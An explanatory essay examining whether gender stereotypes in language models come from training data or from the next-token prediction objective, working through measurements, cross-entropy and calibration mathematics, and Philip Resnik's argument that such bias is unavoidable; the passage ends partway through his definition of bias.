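# Whether gender stereotypes in language models come from the training data alone or also from the learning objective

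## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of human text, and in the process they also learn to associate certain jobs with a gender, such as nursing with women and carpentry with men. Researchers broadly agree that these associations exist but disagree about where they come from. A model may copy them from the text, or the way it learns may strengthen them or even make them impossible to avoid.

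A gender stereotype in a language model is a tendency to link an occupation, trait or role with one gender when the context leaves the gender open. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, provides an example. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave it the words "The nurse said that" and measured the probabilities for the next word. "She" got about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. The result for "man" reflects ordinary English, since the word specifies a gender, but GPT-2 also favoured "she" by about seven to one after "nurse", which doesn't.

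Models also infer occupation from gender. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers gave four models sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun. A feminine pronoun made the models 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation. Gender stereotypes about jobs persist in models later than GPT-2. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which had twelve models invent people, found that women made up 97.9% of GPT-4o's nurses and 85.8% of GPT-5's.

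### From a corpus to a pronoun

A model's training corpus is the text it learns from. Companies usually keep the corpora of their commercial models secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo family of models, which makes them important to this subject. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied an early OLMo model, OLMo 7B, which learned from 2.46 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a corpus named Dolma.

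Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning, and it works by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. A training program then computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that did follow, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token somewhat more probable next time. The learning objective is the quantity that training tries to minimize or maximize. In pretraining, it is this penalty, called cross-entropy loss, which training tries to minimize.

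A model can learn to associate nurses with women without any text stating that nurses are women. If writers in the corpus follow "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he", the model lowers its penalty by giving "she" more probability.

A model that has only been pretrained, usually called a base model, continues text but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore add post-training, a set of later stages that shape the model's behaviour with example answers, preferences or rewards. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through three such stages. The model learned first from about 2.1 million instructions paired with responses, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards on tasks whose results a program can check.

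A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and decoding is the rule that uses those probabilities to produce text. One rule draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely pronoun still appears occasionally. Other rules discard the less likely tokens before drawing, or increase the probabilities of the likely ones. The choice of rule can change how often each pronoun appears even when the model stays the same. GPT-2's probabilities for the nurse favour "she" by seven to one, but a rule that always took the more likely of the two pronouns would write "she" every time.

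### Reflection, amplification and the male default

Suppose that women make up 80% of the nurses whose gender is revealed in a corpus. A model that describes nurses as women 80% of the time shows reflection, which means it reproduces the association at the same strength as in the corpus. At 95% it shows amplification, which means its association is stronger than the one in the corpus. At 60% it has softened the association, though a reader who sees only the output would still notice more women than men.

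A male default is a general tendency towards masculine forms across occupations. It pushes both nurses and carpenters towards "he", whereas amplification pushes nurses towards "she" and carpenters towards "he". The same models can show both a stereotype and a male default. *ProText* (2026) tested how models handle gender when they rework longer texts. When the original had no gendered pronoun, the models added "she" to texts about a nurse and "he" to texts about a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they chose masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones.

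Models that take in pictures as well as text provide a starker case. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), four such models classified people in images that left gender unclear. They labelled hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of the images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only group they consistently labelled female. Most of the models avoided gender when describing a picture, writing of "the person" arranging flowers, so the male default appeared when they had to choose. These results illustrate the pattern, but they come from image tasks and are weak evidence about text.

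The drift can also run towards women. Gadhia and colleagues found that when OLMo 3 had to supply a worker's gender in a story, it chose women more often than American labour statistics would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Each model therefore needs to be checked for a male default.

The distinction also affects how researchers measure amplification. Thaler and colleagues subtract the share of women in the corpus from the share in a model's texts about an occupation. For the OLMo 7B base model, the result was negative in both construction and office support. The negative result in construction could reflect a sharper stereotype or a male default, but the one in office support, which includes secretaries and receptionists, looks more like a male default. An average over all occupations would hide this difference.

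### The choice of baseline

Whether a model exaggerates gender stereotypes depends on the baseline that researchers compare its gender rates with. They use three baselines: an even split between men and women, labour statistics, and the training corpus. The same output can be an exaggeration relative to one baseline but not another.

Women made up 97.9% of the nurses GPT-4o invented and 85.8% of those GPT-5 invented, so both sets are heavily skewed towards women compared with an even split. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. GPT-4o is above that figure and GPT-5 is slightly below it. But about 2.2% of GPT-5's nurses were non-binary, a group the table has no column for. Without them, women are 87.7% of GPT-5's nurses, slightly above the figure for registered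 nurses but still below the 90.5% for nurse practitioners. OpenAI has not published the training corpus, so nobody outside the company can say whether either model amplifies the skew in its training data.

| Baseline | Women among nurses | GPT-4o (97.9%) | GPT-5 (85.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | Far above | Far above |
| US registered nurses, 2025 | 87.3% | Above | Slightly below |
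| Training corpus | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

GPT-2 has also been judged against two different baselines. Vig and colleagues use an even split, counting a model as unbiased when "he" and "she" are equally likely, and by that measure GPT-2 is plainly stereotyped on the nurse sentence. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 with the American workforce. The team collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" and matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to official occupations. For most of them, GPT-2's gender proportions resembled the real ones, and where they differed they tended to be closer to parity. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Vig and colleagues asked for a pronoun given a job, while Kirk, Jun and colleagues asked for a job given a gender. Still, one reader could conclude that GPT-2 was badly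 biased and another that it was roughly accurate.

Kirk and colleagues also asked whether a language model should reflect existing inequalities or correct them. The choice between an even split and labour statistics as a target depends largely on how one answers that question, which is about values. Measuring what training adds, however, requires using the corpus as the baseline. The corpus also differs from the workforce. In the sample of Dolma that Thaler and colleagues examined, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. A model could copy Dolma perfectly and still under-represent women relative to labour statistics.

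Output alone is therefore weak evidence of what causes a stereotype. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a comparison of 22 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" in over 45% of completions about female-typed occupations and "he" in under 4%. The researchers attribute the general pattern to biases in the training data. They may well be right, but the figures would look the same if the data had a milder skew and training had doubled it.

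### How the dispute became public

The disagreement reached a wide audience in June 2020, after an image system turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. Researchers at Duke University had released the system, called PULSE, which turns pixelated photographs into sharp ones. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to a comment about the dangers of bias, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because it relied on a network that had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

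Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected in a reply quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The objection went beyond learning objectives. In a tutorial that VentureBeat covered at the time, Gebru argued that fairness involves society as well as data sets and mathematics.

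The Gradient collected other replies that dealt more directly with how the bias arises. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, wrote that systems amplify even a small bias in their data, and that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible to make. El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed to the penalty used in training. Even with the whole American population as data, he wrote, one common penalty would make almost everyone look white, while another might produce more black faces. His argument was one line long and would need experimental support, but it makes the learning objective a possible source of bias.

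On June 22 LeCun posted a 17-part clarification. He wrote that he would have used the word "only" if he had meant that data was the sole cause, and he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (another name for the learning objective) and how people deploy the system. He still held that data was the primary source in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw input. By then the two sides agreed that data was not the only cause, but they did not get as far as discussing how much the other causes contributed. The exchange turned into an argument about tone and about who listens to whom, and LeCun soon left Twitter after apologising for how he had communicated.

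In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, Google researcher Sara Hooker (2021) argues against blaming data alone. Hooker calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Part of the argument is that repairing data is difficult, because it requires knowing in advance which features cause the trouble and having labels for every protected attribute and every proxy (an indirect sign of such an attribute). If design choices contribute too, developers have easier things to adjust, such as how long training runs and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single record. Hooker argues that both can change how accurate a model is for groups the data under-represents. This is good reason to doubt that learning algorithms are neutral in general. It does not show that next-token prediction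 in particular strengthens the tie between "nurse" and "she", since accuracy for a small group and the strength of a stereotype are different quantities.

### Four claims and a test

"The bias is in the data" can stand for several claims, and people have often defended one while their critics attacked another.

The mildest claim is that without skewed data there would be no stereotype. LeCun's remark about Senegal is an example, and it leaves open what a model does with a skew in its data. A stronger claim, which Hooker disputes, is that the objective reproduces the skew without adding to it. A competing claim is that the objective exaggerates the skew. A fourth is that the objective makes stereotypes unavoidable in any model trained on human text, because a model that predicts human writing well must also predict its stereotypes. The computational linguist Philip Resnik has argued for a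 version of this.

Several of these can be true together. A learner that exaggerates still needs something to exaggerate, so skewed data could be necessary even if amplification is real. Perfect copying is also compatible with unavoidability, because a faithful copy of text full of stereotypes will be full of them too. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the data or the objective is to blame. Copying and exaggeration exclude each other only for the same model, association and measure, so a model might copy the stereotype for one occupation and exaggerate it for another.

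Two experiments would distinguish the claims. The first would vary the learner while keeping the corpus fixed, and the second would vary the corpus while keeping the learner fixed.

| Claim | Same corpus, different learners | Same learner, different corpora |
|---|---|---|
| No stereotype without skewed data | Any result fits | The stereotype goes when the skew goes |
| The objective only copies | Gender rates match the corpus every time | Gender rates follow the corpus up and down |
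| The objective exaggerates | Rates overshoot the corpus, perhaps by different amounts | A skewed corpus gives a stronger skew; a balanced one stays balanced |
| Stereotypes are unavoidable with human text | Every learner that predicts the text well has them | They go only if the text stops resembling ordinary human writing |

In practice, the effects of the learner and the corpus are hard to isolate. "The learner" covers the model's size, architecture and length of training as well as the objective. If two learners trained on the same corpus produce different gender rates, something other than the data contributes to the difference, but a researcher can attribute it to next-token prediction only by changing the objective and keeping the rest fixed. In the corpus, swapping "he" and "she" in every sentence about nurses balances the pronouns, but first names, hobbies and adjectives may still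 be associated with women, and a stereotype that survives the swap could come from those. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not help much either, because post-training changes both the text and the objective.

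## What next-token prediction rewards

Researchers have difficulty separating the objective's effect from that of the rest of the learner in experiments, but they can calculate it. Cross-entropy loss has a short formula, so they can work out which probabilities minimize it and compare them with the frequencies in the corpus.

### The lowest possible loss

For each token in the training corpus, the model receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to that token and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the token, 0.693 nats if q was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if q was 0.01. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.

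Take a context that occurs many times, such as "the nurse said that". Let p(w) be the share of those occurrences in which the token w comes next, and q(w) the model's probability for w. The average penalty is

L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) ln p(w) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Training cannot change it because it does not contain q. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which measures how far q is from p. It equals −Σ p(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)]. Because ln x is at most x − 1, the sum without the minus sign is at most Σ [q(w) − p(w)], which cannot exceed zero because p and q are both probability distributions. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it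 is zero only when q and p agree on every token.

In every context, the loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus's frequencies. The best possible model reflects the corpus, reproducing each gender association at the strength it has there. Specialists treat this as standard. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why a model's probabilities come to match training frequencies, and Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a good language model as one that closely approximates the text's distribution.

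However, most long contexts occur only once in the corpus, so the observed frequency of each continuation is either 0 or 1. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would have memorised the corpus. Developers want a model that predicts new text of the same kind, so for long contexts p has to mean the probability of each continuation in the wider body of writing that the corpus samples.

### Seven hundred "she" and three hundred "he"

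Suppose a context occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "she" 700 times and by "he" 300 times. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. This is the entropy of the data, and no model can achieve a lower loss from this context alone.

| Probability of "she" | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (parity) | 0.693 | 0.082 |
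| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 (corpus rate) | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 for "she" are equally far from the corpus rate of 0.7, but exaggerating the stereotype to 0.9 adds almost twice as much to the loss as ignoring it at 0.5. Because the loss is logarithmic, moving from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it a little on each of the 700 sentences with "she" but raises it from 1.204 to 2.303 nats on each of the 300 with "he". At a probability of 1, a single "he" would make the loss infinite. Exaggeration adds as much to the loss as parity does when the probability of "she" reaches about 0.86.

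Cross-entropy loss penalises a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability when the corpus favours one of them, because that model predicts the corpus less well than one that reproduces the skew. If one pronoun appears 70% of the time in a given context, training moves the model's probability for it towards 0.7. The objective therefore rewards learning the stereotype up to its strength in the text and penalises exaggerating it.

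### Scoring only right and wrong answers

The result changes if the objective counts only whether each guess is correct. The best strategy is then to answer "she" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time is right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) analysed this effect in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, using classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. They measured amplification as the share of items that a classifier puts in a category minus the share that belongs there. They first considered the ideal, or most accurate possible, classifier for two categories whose features follow bell curves and are independent within each category. If one category holds three-quarters of the items and the average features of the two are only half a standard deviation apart,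 the ideal classifier puts nearly everything in the larger category, because the features differ too little to outweigh the difference in size. On a real dataset about drug use, where the larger category held 78% of the records, a classifier of this type overshot that share by 12 percentage points. Reducing such an overshoot would make the ideal classifier less accurate, so Leino and colleagues call it unavoidable.

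Some of the best-known evidence of amplification comes from systems that output a single label. Leino and colleagues describe a set of pictures in which the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man, while a model was five times as likely to predict a woman. This evidence transfers poorly to next-token prediction because, unlike a classifier that must choose one label, a language model can express a 70% majority as a probability of 0.7.

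Language models do face right-or-wrong scoring later in their development. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, the best response is always to guess rather than say "I don't know". The paper is about false statements, but the same arithmetic applies to pronouns, and to a decoding rule that always picks the likelier pronoun.

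### How the probabilities move during training

Real training may stop before the loss reaches its lowest point, or may be unable to reach it. How the model's predictions change during training depends partly on how it produces probabilities. It computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two pronouns, the probability of "she" is q = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the score of "she" minus the score of "he".

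Differentiating the loss with respect to z gives a simple result:

dL/dz = q − p

The slope is q, the model's probability of "she", minus p, its probability in the data. Training moves z, the score of "she", in the direction opposite to the slope, so it raises z while q is below p and stops when the two are equal.

Suppose three occupations have corpus rates of 95%, 70% and 55% women, and the model starts with even odds for each. If every training step changes z by the full difference between p and q, the probabilities of "she" change as follows.

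| Rate in the corpus | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 61% | 81% | 95% |
| 70% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| 55% | 50% | 51% | 54% | 55% |

Strong skews appear first. The initial slope for the 95% occupation is nine times that for the 55% one, so after a single step the 95% occupation is visibly stereotyped and the 55% one is almost neutral. Relative to the distance it has to cover, though, the 95% occupation moves more slowly. After five steps it has covered 68% of the way, against about 76% for the 55% one. Common occupations also move sooner than rare ones, because the total slope adds up over the corpus.

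In this simple case, early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum) weakens every stereotype. The model ranks the occupations correctly but understates all the differences. Amplification requires something else to push a probability past its target.

### Occupations that share parameters

The calculation above gave each occupation its own score. A language model instead stores what it learns in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and uses the same parameters for many occupations and other contexts.

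A very limited model that could not tell nurses from pharmacists would have to give both the same probability of "she". If the corpus rates were 90% for nurses and 60% for pharmacists, with equal numbers of sentences about each, the model's cross-entropy loss would be lowest at the average, 75%. The model would then soften the stereotype for nurses by 15 percentage points and amplify the one for pharmacists by 15, even though it had reached the lowest loss its design allows. If nurses were nine times as common in the corpus, the best shared probability would be 87%, which is 3 points too low for nurses and 27 too high for pharmacists.

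Pooling similar occupations in this way can amplify stereotypes under next-token prediction, and it tends to affect rare occupations that resemble common, strongly stereotyped ones. An average over occupations can hide the effect, because the average gender rate over all sentences matches the corpus exactly in both versions of the example. Current models are large enough to distinguish nurses from pharmacists, but they may still pool statistics for jobs that rarely appear in the corpus.

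A limited model can predict the wrong probabilities even when it distinguishes its inputs. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. The true probability is 0% on the left, 50% in a middle region and 100% on the right. A smooth curve cannot follow those steps, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss rises through the middle region to about 80% near its right edge, where the true probability is still 50%. If a model placed occupations on a single scale from masculine to feminine and used such a curve to predict pronouns, it could overstate the probability of "she" for mildly feminine jobs for the same reason.

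Regularisation is another source of error. It adds a penalty, usually on large parameter values, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. If the penalty shrinks what the model has learned about an occupation, the prediction moves back towards the general rate for all workers. This weakens the stereotype, but the general rate in a corpus may itself be masculine, as the counts from Dolma suggest. Predictions for nurses would then move a long way towards "he" and those for carpenters only a little towards "she", so the result could resemble a male default.

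### Scarce data and weak clues

The second result of Leino and colleagues is more relevant to language models because it concerns logistic regression, which is also trained on cross-entropy loss. The two categories were equally common, so an ideal classifier would show no amplification. The researchers generated data with a few strong clues and many weak ones, most of which pointed to the same category. When there were few training examples, gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce its loss, gave the weak clues too much weight. Together, they tilted the predictions towards the category most of them favoured.

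The tilt shrank as the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000, and it disappeared when the weak clues were reliable enough. The analysis assumes two categories and independent, normally distributed features. It measures the final choices rather than the probabilities, and it does not cover language models.

In ordinary prose, the words around "nurse" often include several weak cues to gender. An adjective, a hobby and a first name may each make "she" slightly more likely. A model that gave each cue a little too much weight would assign "she" a higher probability than the corpus supports. A corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains enough examples of a common adjective, but it might contain too few of an unusual combination of a job and a hobby.

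### A model that misses the cue

A model can match the overall rate exactly and still handle individual cases badly. Suppose a corpus describes 100 nurses, 70 women and 30 men, and each description contains a cue to the person's gender, such as a name or an earlier pronoun. A model that does not use the cue gives "she" a probability of 0.7 for every nurse.

If the model draws its pronouns at random from those probabilities, it is expected to call 21 of the 30 men "she" and 21 of the 70 women "he". It would then write "she" 70 times in total, which matches the number of women, so there is no amplification by the overall measure. But it would misgender 70% of the men and 30% of the women.

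Cross-entropy loss instead rewards a model for using a decisive cue, which could cut its loss on these pronouns from 0.611 nats to nearly zero. The saving is smaller in occupations dominated by one gender. If 98% of the workers in some job are women, a model that ignores the cue has a loss of only 0.098 nats per pronoun, about a sixth as much, but would misgender 98% of the men. The incentive to learn the cue is therefore weakest where ignoring it does the most harm to the minority. However, the model does not need to learn the cue separately for each job. A man referred to as "his" early in a sentence will usually be "he" later on, whatever his occupation, and the model can learn that pattern from the whole corpus.

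Some models cannot use the cue at all. Kalai and colleagues discuss the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words with "He", a trigram model's only input is "out of". It has no way to determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and if the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models can use thousands of preceding words, so when they miss a cue, the cause is more likely to be what they learned than a lack of context.

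A model may also learn from minority data late in training. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the total loss into a part from a majority group and a much smaller part from a minority. They use the term "stereotypical predictor" for a solution that minimises only the majority's part. Under their assumptions, every stereotypical predictor is close to a true solution for all the data, and for nearly all parameter values, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's. Training can therefore reach a stereotypical predictor first, and it then takes a long time to leave because the slopes of the loss there are tiny.

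Their experiments used pictures and tables. In one, they removed 99% of the examples in one of ten image categories, and a standard image network got almost none of that category right for about 60 passes through the data. In another, they trained a network with cross-entropy loss to predict income from census records, 3% of which were for high-income women. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, the network needed roughly four times that much additional training to reach 90% for those women. Larger image models generally needed less extra training, but still needed some.

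The theory covers any smooth loss whose majority part has well-behaved minima and whose minority part is small throughout. The 70/30 example does not meet these conditions, so the theory does not predict that it will overshoot. The loss on the "she" sentences alone has no minimum at any finite score, because it keeps falling as the probability of "she" approaches 1, and the "he" sentences push back harder as that probability rises. The result is a better guide to how slowly a model might learn to recognise male nurses from a cue. However, Bachoc and colleagues did not test language models, and their counts of repeated passes do not carry over directly to models that see most of their text once.

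### Calibration and its limits

The model that misses the cue is what forecasters would call calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated for pronouns if "she" comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model gave "she" a probability of 70%. Several theoretical results link calibration to minimising a loss.

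Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied models that are trained to predict a yes-or-no outcome for people in different groups by minimising the average loss, with no correction for fairness. Their main theorem bounds the calibration gap, the average difference within groups between the predicted and actual rates. The gap is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the group. The theorem holds for squared error and cross-entropy loss.

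For stereotypes, the outcome in this result is "she" or "he" and the groups are occupations. The result requires a sufficiently flexible model, enough data, and features that roughly predict the group. The last condition is easy to meet because the text usually names the occupation. Under these conditions, a model close to the lowest possible loss must have gender rates close to the true ones within each occupation, so large amplification is impossible.

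The guarantee is loose, though. In the example of nurses and pharmacists with a shared rate of 75%, the excess loss is 0.063 nats, so the theorem ensures only that the average gap is below 71 points. The actual average is 15 points. The bound for an individual group is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share, so it is weaker for rarer groups. Pronouns after the names of occupations are a tiny part of a corpus, so a language model could have a very low overall loss and still be far off on some of them.

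Liu and colleagues also proved that a predictor near the minimum loss must generally violate separation, the requirement that people with the same outcome get the same average score whatever their group. With pronouns, for example, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.7 for a woman who is a nurse and 0.1 for a woman who is a carpenter. The size of the violation depends on how much the groups' rates differ and on how much uncertainty the features leave about the outcome. The violation can vanish if a cue settles each person's gender and the model uses it. Otherwise, more data will not help. In logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people, calibration across groups improved as the training set grew, but separation did not.

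Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably reduce its loss, a weaker condition than being nearly perfect. If a model predicted 90% whenever the true probability was 70%, a developer could lower the loss by changing every 90% to 70%. A large network could represent that adjustment itself, so it should already have learned it after long training. Logistic regression cannot represent it, which is why their S-curve stays wrong. They also explain that older image classifiers became poorly calibrated because they fitted small training sets so closely that low loss on those sets no longer meant low loss on new pictures. Language models trained on a huge corpus for about one pass are at less risk of this.

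Two results from 2025 apply this reasoning to language models. Kalai and colleagues consider scaling up or down the probabilities of all texts to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If this would lower cross-entropy loss, the model has not reached a minimum, so a sufficiently flexible base model should need no such correction. This checks calibration at only one threshold, which is much weaker than full calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues group a model's possible answers by meaning and ask whether its confidence in the most likely group matches how often that group is correct. They prove that the two match exactly when no adjustment from a certain family can lower the loss. The claim that pretraining finds those adjustments is partly conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements.

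Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were calibrated in nearly every case, even the small ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and within one model family this was associated with preference training rather than with learning from example answers. The theory allows any grouping of answers, so one could group stories by the nurse's gender, but the researchers did not run that test.

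A model can be perfectly calibrated overall without reflecting the skew in its training data for each occupation. For example, a model that gives "she" a 75% probability for both nurses and pharmacists is calibrated if "she" follows in 75% of those cases combined. But it still amplifies the skew for pharmacists if "she" follows less than 75% of the time for them. Detecting this requires checking calibration separately for each occupation.

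Small errors can accumulate in longer texts, because a model learns to predict each token from human writing but builds on its own earlier words when it writes a story. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound showing that, in the worst case, even a low cross-entropy loss guarantees little about long outputs. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the drift in four families of base models. As the texts grew longer, the models' choices became more random than human writing, and larger models were little better on ordinary prose. At the rate of improvement they consider typical, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. These measurements average over all tokens and do not isolate pronouns, but they are evidence against the idea that next-token prediction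 generally makes a model's choices more extreme than its data.

### Does the loss cause amplification?

Surveys often name the learning objective as a cause of gender bias. In *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) list the choice of loss as one factor in what they call bias overamplification in language models. They reason that training objectives put accuracy first, which can lead a model to exploit irregularities in the data and rely on features such as gender even when these are irrelevant to the task.

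The survey is right that cross-entropy loss rewards a model for using "nurse" as a clue to "she", whether the inference is fair or a stereotype. This explains why a model learns the association, but not why it would amplify it by learning a stronger association than the one in the text. If a model can represent the corpus rates, going beyond them raises the loss. The survey's reasoning about accuracy would apply to an objective that scored answers only as right or wrong, because exaggerating the association can improve that score.

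Theories of amplification give the survey little support either, partly because they use the word for different things. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a larger gap in error rates between two groups when one model learns from both than when each group has its own model. A model could meet this definition without exaggerating any link between a job and a gender. The paper finds that such amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large, and that the right amount of regularisation or stopping training earlier may prevent it. Its mathematics covers linear models with squared error and normally distributed features, where the numbers of examples and features grow together without limit. The paper cautions that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks, which include all current language models.

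Cross-entropy loss can still contribute to exaggerated stereotypes when the model is too limited or the data too scarce, as when a model applies the gender rate for nurses to pharmacists. If the loss itself favoured exaggeration, a model that minimised it more successfully would drift further from the corpus rates. If the exaggeration instead comes from limited capacity, scarce data or incomplete training, a more flexible model trained on more text with the same objective should move closer to those rates.

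## The argument that predicting human text makes stereotypes unavoidable

A model that moves closer to the rates in its training corpus will still have stereotypes, because human writing is full of them. Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, argues from this that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers design large language models. His September 2025 article in *Computational Linguistics* is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

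### From good prediction to stereotypes

The argument starts from the fact that cross-entropy loss measures how closely a model's predictions match human text, regardless of whether that text is true or fair.

People write text based on what they know and believe. Resnik expresses this as a joint probability, Pr(x, w), where w is the words and x is the hidden mental events that lead to them. The training data contains only w. The hidden part includes grammar and an everyday sense of how objects behave, but also stereotypes about gender and race.

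A model could in principle predict the words without recovering anything like x. Resnik accepts this, but thinks it would be "shocking" if models that predict so well had not captured important parts of x. He bases this on plausibility rather than deduction. Whether models capture x hardly matters for the simplest gender stereotypes, because a model can learn that "she" often follows "the nurse said that" without a theory of writers' minds.

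The hidden structure matters more for links that no sentence states. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention together. Both often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect them, and it can build longer chains of association in the same way. In the Maryland Today interview *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, he notes that writers also describe nurses with words such as "gentle" and "pretty". A model can therefore associate nursing with women through several such words as well as through pronouns.

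### Three statements about nurses

The next step is the most open to dispute. Resnik holds that nothing in the distribution of words distinguishes the patterns a model may use from those it shouldn't. He illustrates this with three statements that are all statistically true in the United States today.

| Statement about nurses | What makes it true | Acceptable basis for judging a person? |
|---|---|---|
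| A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker | The meaning of the word | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work | Present custom | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | Present custom, since most nurses are women | In many contexts, no |

In a corpus, harmless associations and stereotypes take the same form, as words that occur together more often than chance, and next-token prediction rewards a model for learning both. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what the word means and near "she" because most nurses today are women. But only some associations are acceptable grounds for guessing someone's job. Guessing from scrubs that someone is a nurse harms nobody, but guests at a party shouldn't guess it from a woman's dress, even if the statistics supported the guess.

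Some readers rejected the party example when a preprint came out in June 2024. In the comments on Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, Philip Taylor asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics justified it. Resnik replied that the point was subtler than drawing a firm conclusion about an individual. He argued that even if members of some group defaulted on loans more often, a bank could not acceptably refuse someone a loan on that basis alone, because it would be ignoring everything else it knew about the applicant. In his notation, the bank would be using Pr(X | G), where X is default and G is the group, when it should be using Pr(X | G, A, B, C), which includes the applicant's other properties.

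This reply works well when a model ignores a cue and calls a male nurse "she", but less well for "the nurse said that", where the context contains no other information about the nurse for the model to ignore. Another commenter, Jarek Weckwerth, made a similar point about image generators, which must give a nurse some gender even when the user has specified none. An objection to "she" in such cases needs another reason, such as the worry that repeating the assumption helps it persist.

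### Bias as reliance on prior expectations

Resnik defines bias as a tendency to act on prior expectations instead of the input. If a is the input and o the output, the definition is

B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. P(o | a) is the probability of each output given the input, and P(o) is its probability when the system ignores the input. The less the input changes the output, the smaller the divergence and the larger the bias. A system that always does the same thing whatever it is told has infinite bias.

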